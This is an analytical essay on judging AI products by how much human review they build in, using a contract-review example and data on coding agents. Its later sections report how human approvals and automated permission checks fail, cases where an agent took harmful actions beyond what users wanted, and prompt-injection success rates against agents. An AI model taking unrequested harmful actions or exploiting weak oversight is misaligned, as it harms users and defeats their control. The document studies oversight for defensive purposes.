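# Judging an AI product by its design when a rival would earn the same revenue

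## The argument that design can matter when revenue does not

Many companies build AI products on models that other companies train. Someone who worries about the risks of advanced AI and is deciding whether to found or fund such a company has to consider both whether the product's revenue speeds up AI development and what the product does once customers have it. If a rival would have earned the same money from the same customers, the revenue may have almost no effect on the speed of AI development. The product's design can still matter, because the rival might have sold something that acts more on its own and that people check less.

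Two hypothetical products for reviewing contracts run on the same language model, and both can find an unfavourable clause and rewrite it. The confirming tool shows a lawyer each proposed change and waits for her to accept or reject it. The sending tool makes all the changes and emails the finished contract to the other side. In this example, a start-up, called the entrant, is considering whether to build the confirming tool.

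The counterfactual is what would have happened if the entrant had not built its product. Suppose a hundred law firms would buy the confirming tool, and without it ninety would have bought the sending tool at the same price while ten kept reviewing contracts by hand. Nine tenths of the entrant's revenue is then replaceable revenue, which a rival would have earned from the same customers, and only the remaining tenth is new to the AI industry.

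The two tools have the same capability but differ in autonomy, which is how far the designers let a product act without its user's involvement. They therefore also differ in human review, which means a person examining the system's plan, action or output with the power to stop or change it. A lawyer who reads the contract after the email has gone out is not reviewing it in this sense. Over time a profession also settles into a usage norm, the amount of review that users, buyers and vendors treat as ordinary. A tool that skips clause-by-clause sign-off looks reckless if most firms require it, while a tool that asks for confirmation looks slow if most firms let contracts go out unread.

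### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give a finer scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They treat autonomy as a decision that developers make, separate from what an agent (software that takes actions through tools such as a browser) can do and from where it runs. To show this, they describe five versions of an agent that differ only in the user's role. Each version has the same model, tools and computer, and each gets the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The table gives their research example and a contract-review equivalent.

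| User's role | The research task | Contract review |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and does the work; the agent offers search queries, summaries and code completions | The lawyer picks a clause and calls up a rewrite |
| Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan, splits the tasks with it and can take over its work at any time | The lawyer takes the liability clauses, the tool takes the definitions, and both edit one draft |
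| Consultant | The agent plans and leads, and checks its direction and references with the user, who can comment or pause it but not take over | The tool rewrites the contract and pauses to find out which risks the client will accept |
| Approver | The agent works alone and contacts the user only for a password, an obstacle or a consequential sign-off | The tool finishes the contract and waits for sign-off before sending |
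| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch | The tool rewrites and sends; the lawyer can read the log |

The sending tool leaves the lawyer as an observer. Her role with the confirming tool is harder to classify, because what looks like the same screen could put her in either of two roles. If she chooses the clause and the tool only offers wording, she is an operator. If the tool works through the whole contract on its own plan and shows her thirty accept buttons, she is closer to an approver.

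A small change to a product can change its user's role. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes the checkpoint, a pause that occurs at a fixed step whatever the quality of the output. Adding a checkpoint makes the user an approver at that step, and removing one moves her closer to being an observer. A single checkpoint before the email goes out would make the sending tool's user an approver. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, uses the same five roles and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises.

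The scale measures the user's involvement, which is not always human review, because Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user. A product could therefore rank low on the scale while software does all the accepting and rejecting. Versions of the scale also differ at the top level. Feng and colleagues give the observer no control except an off-switch, whereas Safin and Balta let the observer intervene, which matters if the product is about to send a contract.

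### Why revenue comes into it

People ask about revenue because application companies pay model developers, and some fear that these payments speed up frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its main revenue as consumption-based, meaning that it rises with use, and expects this to continue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). A contract tool running on Claude therefore sends Anthropic some money for every contract it processes. It is hard to say how much of that money funds new models. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and computing and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, but Anthropic needs computing power both to develop models and to run them for customers.

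Investors matter as well as customers. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* puts Anthropic and OpenAI's combined cash burn at more than $30 billion a year, mostly for training. *Idea to reduce investment in large training runs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that investors will keep paying for OpenAI's large training runs only if they expect the company to charge more for its models than the computing costs. If that is right, a customer contributes her own payment and also gives investors some evidence that other customers will pay.

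An application company's revenue doesn't determine how much it pays AI developers, though. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Стартапы устали платить за чужой ИИ*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, fell from 50% to −50% as it used more tokens, the units of text by which developers bill. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs, so at the low point Harvey was spending about $1.50 for each dollar it earned. The margin later rose back above zero with the help of Harvey's own model. Two contract tools could therefore earn the same revenue from the same firms and pay Anthropic or OpenAI very different amounts. A rival's equal revenue answers the worry about frontier AI only if the entrant and the rival would buy roughly the same amount from developers.

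Some people think the worry is small. In 2023, contributors to LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned with AI safety write, distinguished capabilities companies, which advance the state of the art, from product companies, which only use existing models. A company that makes a calorie-counting app with an existing model is a product company. One contributor thought that product companies do not meaningfully raise existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), and that product work would be a fine way to build skills for safety research but capabilities work would not.

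The person who drew the distinction was less sure and listed arguments in both directions. Product companies pay vendors, and they compete on the strength of the models underneath, which pushes rivals to buy stronger ones. A founder who takes an idea also displaces someone else, who may end up in a senior job at an AI laboratory. On the other side, the same person suggested that models might become interchangeable, leaving vendors with little to gain, and that displaced founders change course slowly. So far, the evidence is against the suggestion about vendors. The Decoder reports that Anthropic and OpenAI take almost all AI start-up revenue, and that investors such as Sequoia believe most of the value in AI sits with the model makers. The displacement point deserves more attention than it got because it also applies to design. The team that would have built the sending tool may build something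 equally autonomous for accountants instead.

A later LessWrong thread, *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, includes a blunt version of the fear, that any AI start-up is bad because it attracts investment and so shortens the time until very powerful systems arrive. One participant replied that almost all start-ups are good, and that the harmful few are mostly betting on building very powerful general AI or on speeding up AI-driven research. He allowed that companies making AI art might do net harm by drawing investment into the sector. Another participant listed the coding products Cursor and Replit as "neutral / debatable". These judgments are based on companies' effects on capabilities and investment, and a company that is neutral on both can still change how carefully people check an AI system's work.

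### The five premises

The argument from design takes up that last possibility. Its parts come from different writers, and it needs five premises:

1. If the entrant stayed out, a rival would serve the same demand at about the same time.
2. The rival's product would be more autonomous than the entrant's.
3. The difference would show in real use, so that people would in fact review more.
4. The difference would last, or would spread to other products and users.
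5. More human review would reduce harm.

If all five premises are true, the entrant reduces harm by building, even though it adds nothing to total revenue. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

The benefit can be direct or come through spillover. The direct effect is on the entrant's own users, the ninety firms whose lawyers now see changes that the sending tool would have made and sent without them. Spillover is a change in rivals' products, or in other people's practice, that the entrant's design causes. A rival might add a confirmation screen because buyers have started to demand one, or an insurer might begin to expect clause-by-clause sign-off from firms that never bought either tool. The entrant's sales limit the direct effect, while spillover has no such obvious limit. Spillover is therefore attractive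 to anyone arguing for a small company, but it takes far more evidence to show, since the rival may have added the screen for its own reasons. Spillover can also be harmful. A careful product might persuade hesitant firms that AI contract review is respectable, and some of them would then buy the sending tool because it is faster.

If no rival would have come, the entrant's revenue is all new and the worry about frontier AI applies in full. The design comparison also reverses, because the alternative to the confirming tool is now a lawyer who reads the contract herself, as in the ten firms that would have gone on working by hand. The entrant then reduces human involvement, and the only case left for it is the ordinary one for a useful product. A late rival is more likely than no rival, however. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) predicts that market forces will produce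 valuable applications soon after they become viable. It estimates that extra effort could bring the most obviously profitable applications forward by perhaps only weeks or months, and some others by many months or even years. Contract review seems to be one of the profitable ones. If the rival would have arrived six months later and the entrant sells for three years, the first six months of revenue are new and the design argument applies to the other thirty months.

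If the rival is equally cautious, the entrant's design makes no difference. Since the rival would also earn the same revenue, the decision depends on price, quality and whether the founders would enjoy the work. If the rival is more cautious, every customer the entrant wins gets less review than she would have had with the rival.

The gap can also exist only on the screen. A lawyer who has accepted twenty-five changes may accept the last five without reading them, a habit called approval fatigue. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems for products that cast the user as approver. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval before it can earn revenue has similar risks to one that needs none. The direct effect is then about zero, and it could be negative if the firm trusts a record of approvals for changes that nobody read.

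Suppose instead that lawyers do read the changes, but the difference neither lasts nor spreads. The design still helps lawyers catch bad clauses for as long as the entrant keeps it, and abandoning it later doesn't undo the catches made in the first year. The entrant may not keep it for long, because removing a checkpoint is a small change to software and losing customers to a faster rival is a strong reason to make it. This gradual move towards autonomy in the entrant's own product is drift. A founder might hope that the early design will last. Ought, the laboratory that built the research assistant Elicit, thinks an AI architecture is hard to abandon once it is entrenched, but that this applies much more strongly to systems that learn from final results than to the step-by-step kind it favours.

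The remaining premise, that review reduces harm, may not always hold. Feng and colleagues allow that users can make results worse when the material is too complex for them to follow. A lawyer with no tax training might, for example, strike out a correct tax clause. An entrant that requires review adds cost and delay if the review catches nothing, and does harm if the review introduces errors. The size of the harm also depends on what the product can do. Safin and Balta distinguish a system's autonomy from its agency, meaning what it can perceive and affect, and they treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. They accept a highly autonomous system even under strict compliance rules if it has read-only access, because it cannot alter any official record. A rival that rewrites contracts without a lawyer, but can only save them to a drafts folder, may well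 do less damage than a tool that asks a lawyer to confirm changes and can send the contracts.

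## Choosing the product to compare with

The comparison product is whatever the entrant's customers would otherwise have used. In the contract example, that was the sending tool by assumption. A real entrant has to find out what it is, and a wrong answer can reverse the conclusion even if the founders describe their own product accurately.

Companies that want credit for avoiding greenhouse gas emissions have the same problem. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business association, gives the example of a bicycle in its *Guidance on Avoided Emissions* (2025). Buying one to replace short car trips avoids some emissions, but buying one to replace an old bicycle probably avoids none. The council tells companies to compare with the most likely alternative that does the same job and, if in doubt, to pick the comparison that gives them less credit. It accepts that nobody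 can prove the comparison correct, because the alternative didn't happen.

### The candidates and the evidence

For a contract tool there are five main candidates.

| Candidate | Evidence that customers would have used it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A named rival's current product | Customers' shortlists, lost-deal records, the products that cancelling customers move to | Firms that chose the rival may care less about review |
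| The rival's announced next version | Roadmaps, test versions, the rival's past release dates | Features can arrive late or never |
| The model developer's own assistant | Licences the firm already holds, what its lawyers use now | A firm may pay for licences that few lawyers use |
| A tool the firm builds itself | A budget, engineers, a working prototype | A prototype may never reach daily use |
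| No AI | No tool, no trial and no budget for one | The firm might have bought a tool a year later |

A lost-deal record is the entrant's note of a sale it lost and of the product that won. Most sales teams keep these records, but the records cover the wrong firms, because the comparison concerns firms that bought from the entrant. A firm that chose the sending tool may have done so because its lawyers dislike having to confirm things. Notes on sales the entrant won are more useful, provided they list the other products on the buyer's shortlist.

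Competition regulators also ask what customers would do if a product were missing. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026) include a measure called the diversion ratio. If the price of product A rises and some customers leave, the diversion ratio from A to B is the share of those lost sales that goes to B. The CMA warns that market shares may not reveal customers' closest alternatives when products or tastes vary a lot. The best-selling contract tool could therefore be the wrong comparison for an entrant whose customers are all small tax practices.

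Interviewers can ask customers directly about their second choices. The CMA, a competition regulator, says in *Good practice in the design and presentation of customer survey evidence in merger cases* (2018) that questions about customers' "next best" options are often the most influential part of a survey. It asks for a random sample and neutral wording. A neutral question would be "If our tool had not existed when you signed, how would you be checking contracts today?" Asking "Would you have had to settle for a tool that sends contracts unread?" would lead the customer, and interviewing only the founder's five favourite customers would bias the sample.

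The CMA tends to give more weight to documents that support a company's case for a merger if the company wrote them before it was contemplating the merger. Similarly, a sales note is stronger evidence if the entrant wrote it before anyone asked it to justify itself on safety grounds. The CMA may also give more weight to a survey if the company acted on the results. If interviews pointed to the model developer's assistant as the main alternative and the entrant then cut its price, it evidently believed the interviews.

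### Weighting several candidates

Different customers would have used different things, so the comparison is usually a mixture. Suppose, with invented figures, that ninety of the hundred law firms would have used some AI tool and that the entrant will sell for three years. Interviews suggest that 54 of the ninety would have chosen the sending tool, 27 the model developer's assistant and nine a tool of their own. The sending tool's maker has announced a version with an optional approval screen, and its past release dates suggest that this version will arrive after two years. Over the three years, the sending tool's 60% weight therefore splits into 40% for the current version and 20% for the next one.

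| What the ninety firms would have used | Weight | Contracts going out without a lawyer's approval | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending tool, current version | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Sending tool, next version | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Model developer's assistant | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Tool built in-house | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 55% |

With the confirming tool, no contract goes out until a lawyer has accepted or rejected the changes, so its figure is 0% and the difference on paper is 55 percentage points. An entrant that compared itself only with the current sending tool would claim a difference of 100 points.

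GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, does a similar calculation when it considers what other funders would have done. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) separately estimates the probability that GiveWell's charities change what governments and aid agencies spend, and the value of what that money would otherwise have bought. The table likewise separates the weights from the approval figures, so that a critic who knows the market can dispute the weights and one who has used the products can dispute the approval figures.

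GiveWell (2024) defends using a single best guess, such as 20%, because it has to decide on each grant, but it also publishes the 25th and 75th percentiles to show how unsure it is. An entrant could also give a range around its best guess. Moving 15 points of weight from the current sending tool to the developer's assistant lowers the total from 55% to 41.5%, and moving 15 points the other way raises it to 68.5%. If the entrant's decision would change within that range, a few more interviews are probably worth the time.

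In its in-depth investigations, the CMA compares a merger with the most likely conditions without it, rather than with an average. Doing the same here would mean comparing only with the current sending tool, which has the largest weight, and ignoring the other 60% of the weight. The CMA's method suits a regulator judging one merger, but an entrant has many customers who would have made different choices, so an average describes them better.

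WBCSD does use averages. In its example, a company selling a heat pump in 2024 compares it with a mixture of 90% gas boilers and 10% heat pumps, because some of its buyers would otherwise have bought a heat pump from another company. If another start-up already sells a confirming tool, that tool belongs in the table with a figure of 0%.

### Dating the rival's arrival

If a rival would have shipped the same design six months later, the entrant's direct effect lasts six months, even if the entrant sells the product for ten years. Customers could have had clause-by-clause confirmation from the rival after the first six months.

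But customers don't all switch on the release date. If the maker of the sending tool adds the confirmation screen in an update, every firm that would have used the sending tool gets it in the same week. If a different company releases a tool with that screen, a firm that would have signed a one-year contract for the sending tool might wait until renewal to switch, and the entrant's effect on that firm would last twelve months. Regulation can also end the effect. WBCSD gives the example of a law that requires owners to renovate all buildings by 2030, after which an insulation company can no longer claim credit for avoided emissions. A professional rule that made lawyers approve every AI-edited contract would similarly remove the difference between the two tools.

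To judge whether a company will enter a market, the CMA looks for signs such as the ability and incentive to enter, well-developed plans or significant steps already taken, a history of entering related markets, and existing sellers acting in anticipation. It doesn't treat the lack of a written plan as proof that a company would have stayed out. It also avoids predicting exactly what the new product would look like, but the design argument depends on that kind of detail. A founder may be confident that some contract tool will appear within six months but have little idea whether it will ask for confirmation.

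The rival's release date should also be estimated as a range of possibilities, each with its own probability. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a rival ships the same design after six months, a 30% chance that it takes twelve months, and a 10% chance that nobody does so in the three years the entrant is selling. The most likely length of the effect is six months, but the average is 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.1 × 36, or 10.8 months. A third of that average comes from the 10% chance that no rival appears, and interviews and roadmaps provide the least evidence about that probability.

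### Whether the market would catch up anyway

A roadmap covers only what a company has already planned. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) give more general reasons to expect a short-lived effect, which they call swamping and substitution effects. Market forces may fill many of the best openings at the start, leaving little to speed up. They may also compensate for outside investment. If someone funds a tool for the good it will do, but companies would have built an equivalent for profit, the funder only displaces their work, and progress returns to its old path once the extra money stops. Later automation also makes early work easy to copy, because a task that took a team months becomes trivial once costs have fallen.

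All of this can happen to a confirming tool. A rival that was planning a confirmation screen might see that the entrant has taken the cautious law firms and drop the idea, leaving the number of careful products unchanged. Or the entrant might spend a year perfecting a screen that a rival's coding agent can copy in a week. Forethought adds that advances in the underlying technology can make the work irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. A screen for accepting thirty separate edits may be of little use once models redraft the whole contract in one pass.

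Forethought thinks these effects make such work less valuable but don't rule it out. The market might take a year or two to adjust. A funder can choose applications that the market rewards poorly, or work that will be slow to automate because it needs human input. A successful early product can also show others that an application is worth building. Even a short lead may be valuable at a crucial time. Forethought points out that a small speed-up could bring a protective capability into use before the danger it protects against.

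The reply about timing is strongest for tools meant to protect people, such as those that screen for dangerous pathogens. Using a confirming tool for six months gives firms six months of better-checked contracts. The benefit is greater only if firms form lasting habits in that time.

The reply about poorly served applications is more useful to an entrant, but it also has a problem. If many lawyers want to confirm each change, a rival has good reason to offer that soon, and if hardly any do, the entrant will have few customers. The design argument works best when demand for review is large enough to support a small company but too small to interest a large one. Demand may often be in this range, because some of the harm from an unread contract falls on people who aren't paying for the software. A founder who claims that the market neglects careful tools should still be able to explain why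 customers would buy one from the entrant.

### Customers who would have used no AI

The ten firms that would have gone on working by hand need a separate table, because there the entrant replaces a lawyer's own reading and adds new revenue, which counts against it. Adding them to the table above as a fifth row at 0% would lower the total to 49.5%, averaged over all hundred firms, and make them look like only a slight reduction in the benefit.

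Some customers belong in both tables. WBCSD tells companies to allow for direct rebound effects, such as people heating their homes more once they have a heat pump. Similarly, a firm that would have used the developer's assistant on twenty contracts a month might use the confirming tool on fifty. The comparison is the assistant for twenty of those contracts and a lawyer working alone for the other thirty.

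A founder will often be unsure whether a firm would have gone without AI. In climate accounting, WBCSD lets a company assume that a customer would have kept the old system only with clear justification, because that assumption usually inflates the credit. In the design argument, the credit is inflated by assuming that a hesitant firm would have bought the sending tool, since this turns a possible loss of review into a gain. The cautious assumption is therefore that the firm would have used no AI. But WBCSD ends a claim based on an unrenovated building when most buildings in the region have been renovated, and a no-AI comparison should likewise end once most similar firms have bought a tool.

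### Errors that flatter the entrant

The rival in the comparison should be a product with a name, a price and some customers. It is easy to choose the worst rival imaginable instead, such as a tool that rewrites contracts, sends them and keeps no log. When a company lacks figures for the whole market, WBCSD has it compare with the most widely used products, meaning the top 25% of new sales. At the first stage of a merger review, the CMA assumes the scenario in which the merging companies would compete hardest, but it considers only scenarios with a realistic prospect of happening.

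Another error is to treat the rival's product as fixed. The CMA says its counterfactual "does not seek to ossify the market", and it allows for the improvements a company would have gone on making. The rival might add an approval screen after a client sues over an unread clause, or remove one when a better model comes out. WBCSD has companies redo the comparison for each year's sales, so a new heat pump might be compared with a mix of 90% gas boilers and 10% heat pumps in 2024, and 80% and 20% in 2025. For a heat pump already sold, it keeps the original mix, because a customer who had installed a boiler would have run it for its whole life. A law firm can change its software much more easily, so the entrant should update the comparison for existing customers too.

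Founders also compare their own plans with the settings a rival ships by default. The entrant's plan has a lawyer confirming every clause, while the sending tool sends by default. But the sending tool may have an approval setting that many firms switch on, and its maker has plans of its own. A fair comparison looks at both companies' plans, or both companies' shipped products, at the same date. Shipped settings can also mislead if the company knows that people are watching. When the CMA investigates a completed merger, it may give no weight to the company's unchanged behaviour, because the company has a reason to wait until the investigation is over before changing it. An entrant has a similar reason to keep its confirmation screens while it is raising money from investors who care about safety, so its settings a year after the money arrives are better evidence.

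## Measuring how much human review each product gets and what it catches

Once an entrant knows what its customers would otherwise have used, it can compare that product's design with its own. The design gap between two products is the difference in how much human review their use receives and in how much that review catches. One product can get more review while its reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose lawyers look at every change that tool A makes but spot only one bad change in ten. With tool B, they look at three changes in ten and spot half of the bad ones among them. If bad changes are as common among the changes they review as among those they skip, lawyers catch 10% of tool A's bad changes and 15% of tool B's, although tool A gets more than three times as much review.

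Nearly all the public evidence is about coding agents, because many programmers work publicly on GitHub, which hosts code and records who commented on each change. Law firms publish no comparable records. The coding figures are still useful to someone judging a contract tool, mainly because they show how easily a measure of review can mislead.

### Default settings and actual use

A product's default setting is how it behaves if nobody changes its settings, and anyone can find it by installing the product. Until recently, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code showed an approval prompt by default, which asked the user to allow each command or file change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several plans now start with an automated check instead, in which a second AI model allows or blocks actions in place of the user.

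The old default was a poor guide to what people did. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let almost any command through. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Someone who compared Claude Code with a rival by reading the two manuals would have wrongly concluded that its users approve each action.

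Employers change settings too. Garner Health made the automated check the default for all 550 of its employees, and an administrator can turn it off for a whole company. A law firm's policy could therefore matter more than its software vendor's choice, so an entrant should ask customers which settings they use as well as which product.

### Plans, actions and finished work

People can review an agent's plan before it starts, its actions while it works, or the result. Claude Code's users seem to put most of their effort into the plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done,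 and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

Each instruction from the user set off about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, so checking everything would have meant a lot of reading. A user can also score highly on planning without reviewing anything, by dictating the whole plan and never looking at the code.

A contract tool might give a lawyer a one-page plan to cap the client's liability at the fees paid, shorten the notice period, and leave the governing law alone. The lawyer could check that page carefully in two minutes and then accept thirty edits without reading them. Reviewing the plan would catch a wrong instruction but miss an edit that departs from the plan. A comparison of two tools therefore needs to measure review separately at each point where a person could step in.

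### How often people review the finished work

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code. Other people can comment on it before it is merged, meaning made part of the code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) looked at 230 pull requests that agents wrote and that a person or the agent itself merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026. It counted only projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (a star is roughly a bookmark by another GitHub user). Another person had reviewed 55.7% of the pull requests before merging.

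The ranking is different in older data. AIDev is a collection of more than 900,000 pull requests written by agents. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 from projects with at least 100 stars, dating from December 2024 to July 2025. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged pull requests from AIDev by hand, looking for visible signs that a reviewer had given feedback the agent acted on or had edited the code before the merge.

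| Product | Another person reviewed it (Amplifying) | Median time to merge (Amplifying) | Reviewer's feedback or edits changed it (Peralta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 4.3 hours | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 43 minutes | 29 of 49 (59%) |
| Devin | 41.7% | 17 minutes | 25 of 107 (23%) |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 11 minutes | 1 of 167 (0.6%) |
| Jules | 37.5% | 1.2 hours | no figure |
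| Claude Code | 33.3% | 25 minutes | 0 of 8 |

Cursor comes first in one column and close to last in the other. The columns cover periods about a year apart, and the products changed in between. The measures also differ because Amplifying counts a reviewer who reads a change and approves it unchanged, and Peralta and colleagues do not. Copilot does well on both, which is better evidence than a high score on only one.

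The samples are small as well. If Amplifying's 230 pull requests were spread evenly, each product would have about 38, and a share of one third in a sample of 38 has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. The order of the bottom four products could be chance. The 54 points between Cursor and Claude Code are probably too many for that, although the original AIDev paper, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), has a much smaller gap. In its data, humans alone reviewed 32.6% of Cursor's pull requests and 23.8% of Claude Code's. (Those figures leave out changes that both people and bots reviewed.)

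Measured review rates depend heavily on who counts as a reviewer. Amplifying excludes the pull request's author, so if a programmer asks Claude Code for a change, reads every line and merges it under her own name, the change counts as unreviewed, though it would count as reviewed under the definition used here. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. The equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Whether agents' work got more or less independent review than people's work depended on whether they counted that developer as an independent reviewer.

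They also found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 towards 14%, the usual level for human-written ones, by early 2026. Amplifying's higher figure of 44.3% a few months later may mostly reflect its stricter rule about authors rather than a reversal. Because the share can change this quickly, an entrant should update its review figures whenever it updates the comparison.

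Review records can also misstate how closely a person checked a change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) sorted the human comments on AIDev's pull requests. In projects with both human and agent authors, 26% of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on people's work. The paper's category for genuine human review still included remarks like "lgtm", short for "looks good to me". A project's maintainer may also read a change closely and merge it without commenting, which leaves no record of the review.

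Bot reviews should be counted separately from human reviews. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), which covers 3,109 pull requests, maintainers merged 45.2% of those that only bots had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. More of the bot-reviewed ones were abandoned. The bots may have found more faults, or people may not have cared enough about those changes to look at them. Under either explanation, an entrant shouldn't add bot reviews to human ones and report the total as oversight.

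### Separating design from everything else

Products attract different projects, tasks and users, and each of these affects review. Suppose strict projects review 90% of all changes and relaxed projects review 20%, whichever agent wrote them. If one agent gets 80% of its work from strict projects and another gets 20%, people will review 76% of the first agent's changes and 34% of the second's. This 42-point gap comes entirely from the mix of projects, not from the design of the agents.

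Duma and colleagues found that the rate of visible human participation depended much more on the project than on whether an agent or a person wrote the pull request. Across all 33,596 agent pull requests, 15.9% had some visible human participation. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in their sample, the figure was 30.1% for agents' pull requests and 30.8% for people's.

The products are also used for different tasks. In the original AIDev paper, 42% of Copilot's pull requests were bug fixes, about half of Claude Code's were new features, and 21% of Codex's were documentation, compared with 8% of people's. A reviewer has good reason to spend less time on a corrected help page than on a new payment system. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that people may be giving Codex simpler and better-defined tasks, which would explain its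 fast merges.

Pull request size also matters when comparing review. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found that the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 61 to 96 for the other agents. Claude Code's pull requests also had the longest median wait for a first human review, at 12.6 hours, compared with one to four hours for the others. Kraishan warns that users choose which agent to use and for what, so differences between agents reflect both the quality of the product and the kind of work.

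Some of the apparent difference in users comes from product design. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes how a maintainer assigns Copilot a written request on GitHub, and Copilot writes the code and opens the pull request itself. Because the maintainer isn't the author, GitHub can record her as a reviewer when she checks the result. People mostly use Claude Code on their own computers, where much of the checking happens before any pull request exists. Copilot's high figures therefore probably reflect both a better record of review and more review, since a change proposed in a shared place is easier for a second person to look at.

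An entrant can get better evidence by running its own trial. A law firm could take 200 similar contracts and randomly assign each to the confirming tool or the rival's, with both tools on the settings its lawyers would normally use. With a hundred contracts per tool, the firm could distinguish a 30-point gap in review from chance, but not a five-point gap. The lawyers and the work would be the same for both tools, so a large gap would be due to the design.

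### What people catch when they do review

Approval rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks that many of them are clicking by reflex, but also that most prompts are for safe, routine commands, which a perfectly attentive user would approve too. The rejection rate for plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but users who reject that many plans are at least reading them.

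Measuring what review catches requires knowing which items were bad. For one study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the purpose, with Claude Code asking permission as it went. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

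The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had stopped. Using both would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people. Those who had already got through fifty prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. If lawyers tire at a similar rate, one with thirty accept buttons per contract would be catching far fewer problems before the end of her second contract.

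The 13.6% is probably an underestimate. The testers were working in somebody else's code and would have lost nothing if a database were deleted, whereas a programmer guarding her own company's data would presumably look harder. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, since it sells the product and reports that business users of the automated check ship about 25% more pull requests. But even if real users stopped three times the share that the testers did, that would be only about 41%.

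The 89% alone doesn't show how well the check works, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, or one in 250, which most users could tolerate. But the check also let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic calls the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August 2026 it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

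Anthropic also has evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than it looks because an AI model did the grading, the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and users chose their own mode. Someone about to do something risky may well switch to manual approval because of the risk.

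Automated checks can differ a great deal, and so can the models underneath them. Anthropic commissioned a company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts worked against Anthropic's three newest models with the check on, and 5.83% worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's equivalent on. With the checks off, the rates were 0.09% and 19.03%. Codex's check therefore blocked many attacks that would have worked, while Anthropic's had almost none to block. OpenAI has since released a new version of its check. An entrant comparing itself with a rival built on a different model should test both models with their checks off as well as on, or it will credit its own design for differences that come from the model.

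These results complicate the design argument. An entrant may be proud that its product asks before every action, while its rival has replaced the questions with an automated check. By the tester study's figures, the rival would stop more than six times as many dangerous actions, so the design comparison would favour the product with less human review.

The study covers only one kind of error, though, which is taking actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. A similar check on a contract tool could stop an email to the wrong company, but it wouldn't catch ninety-day payment terms that the client had refused over the phone. Human review is most valuable for mistakes like the payment terms, and an entrant should test for them specifically.

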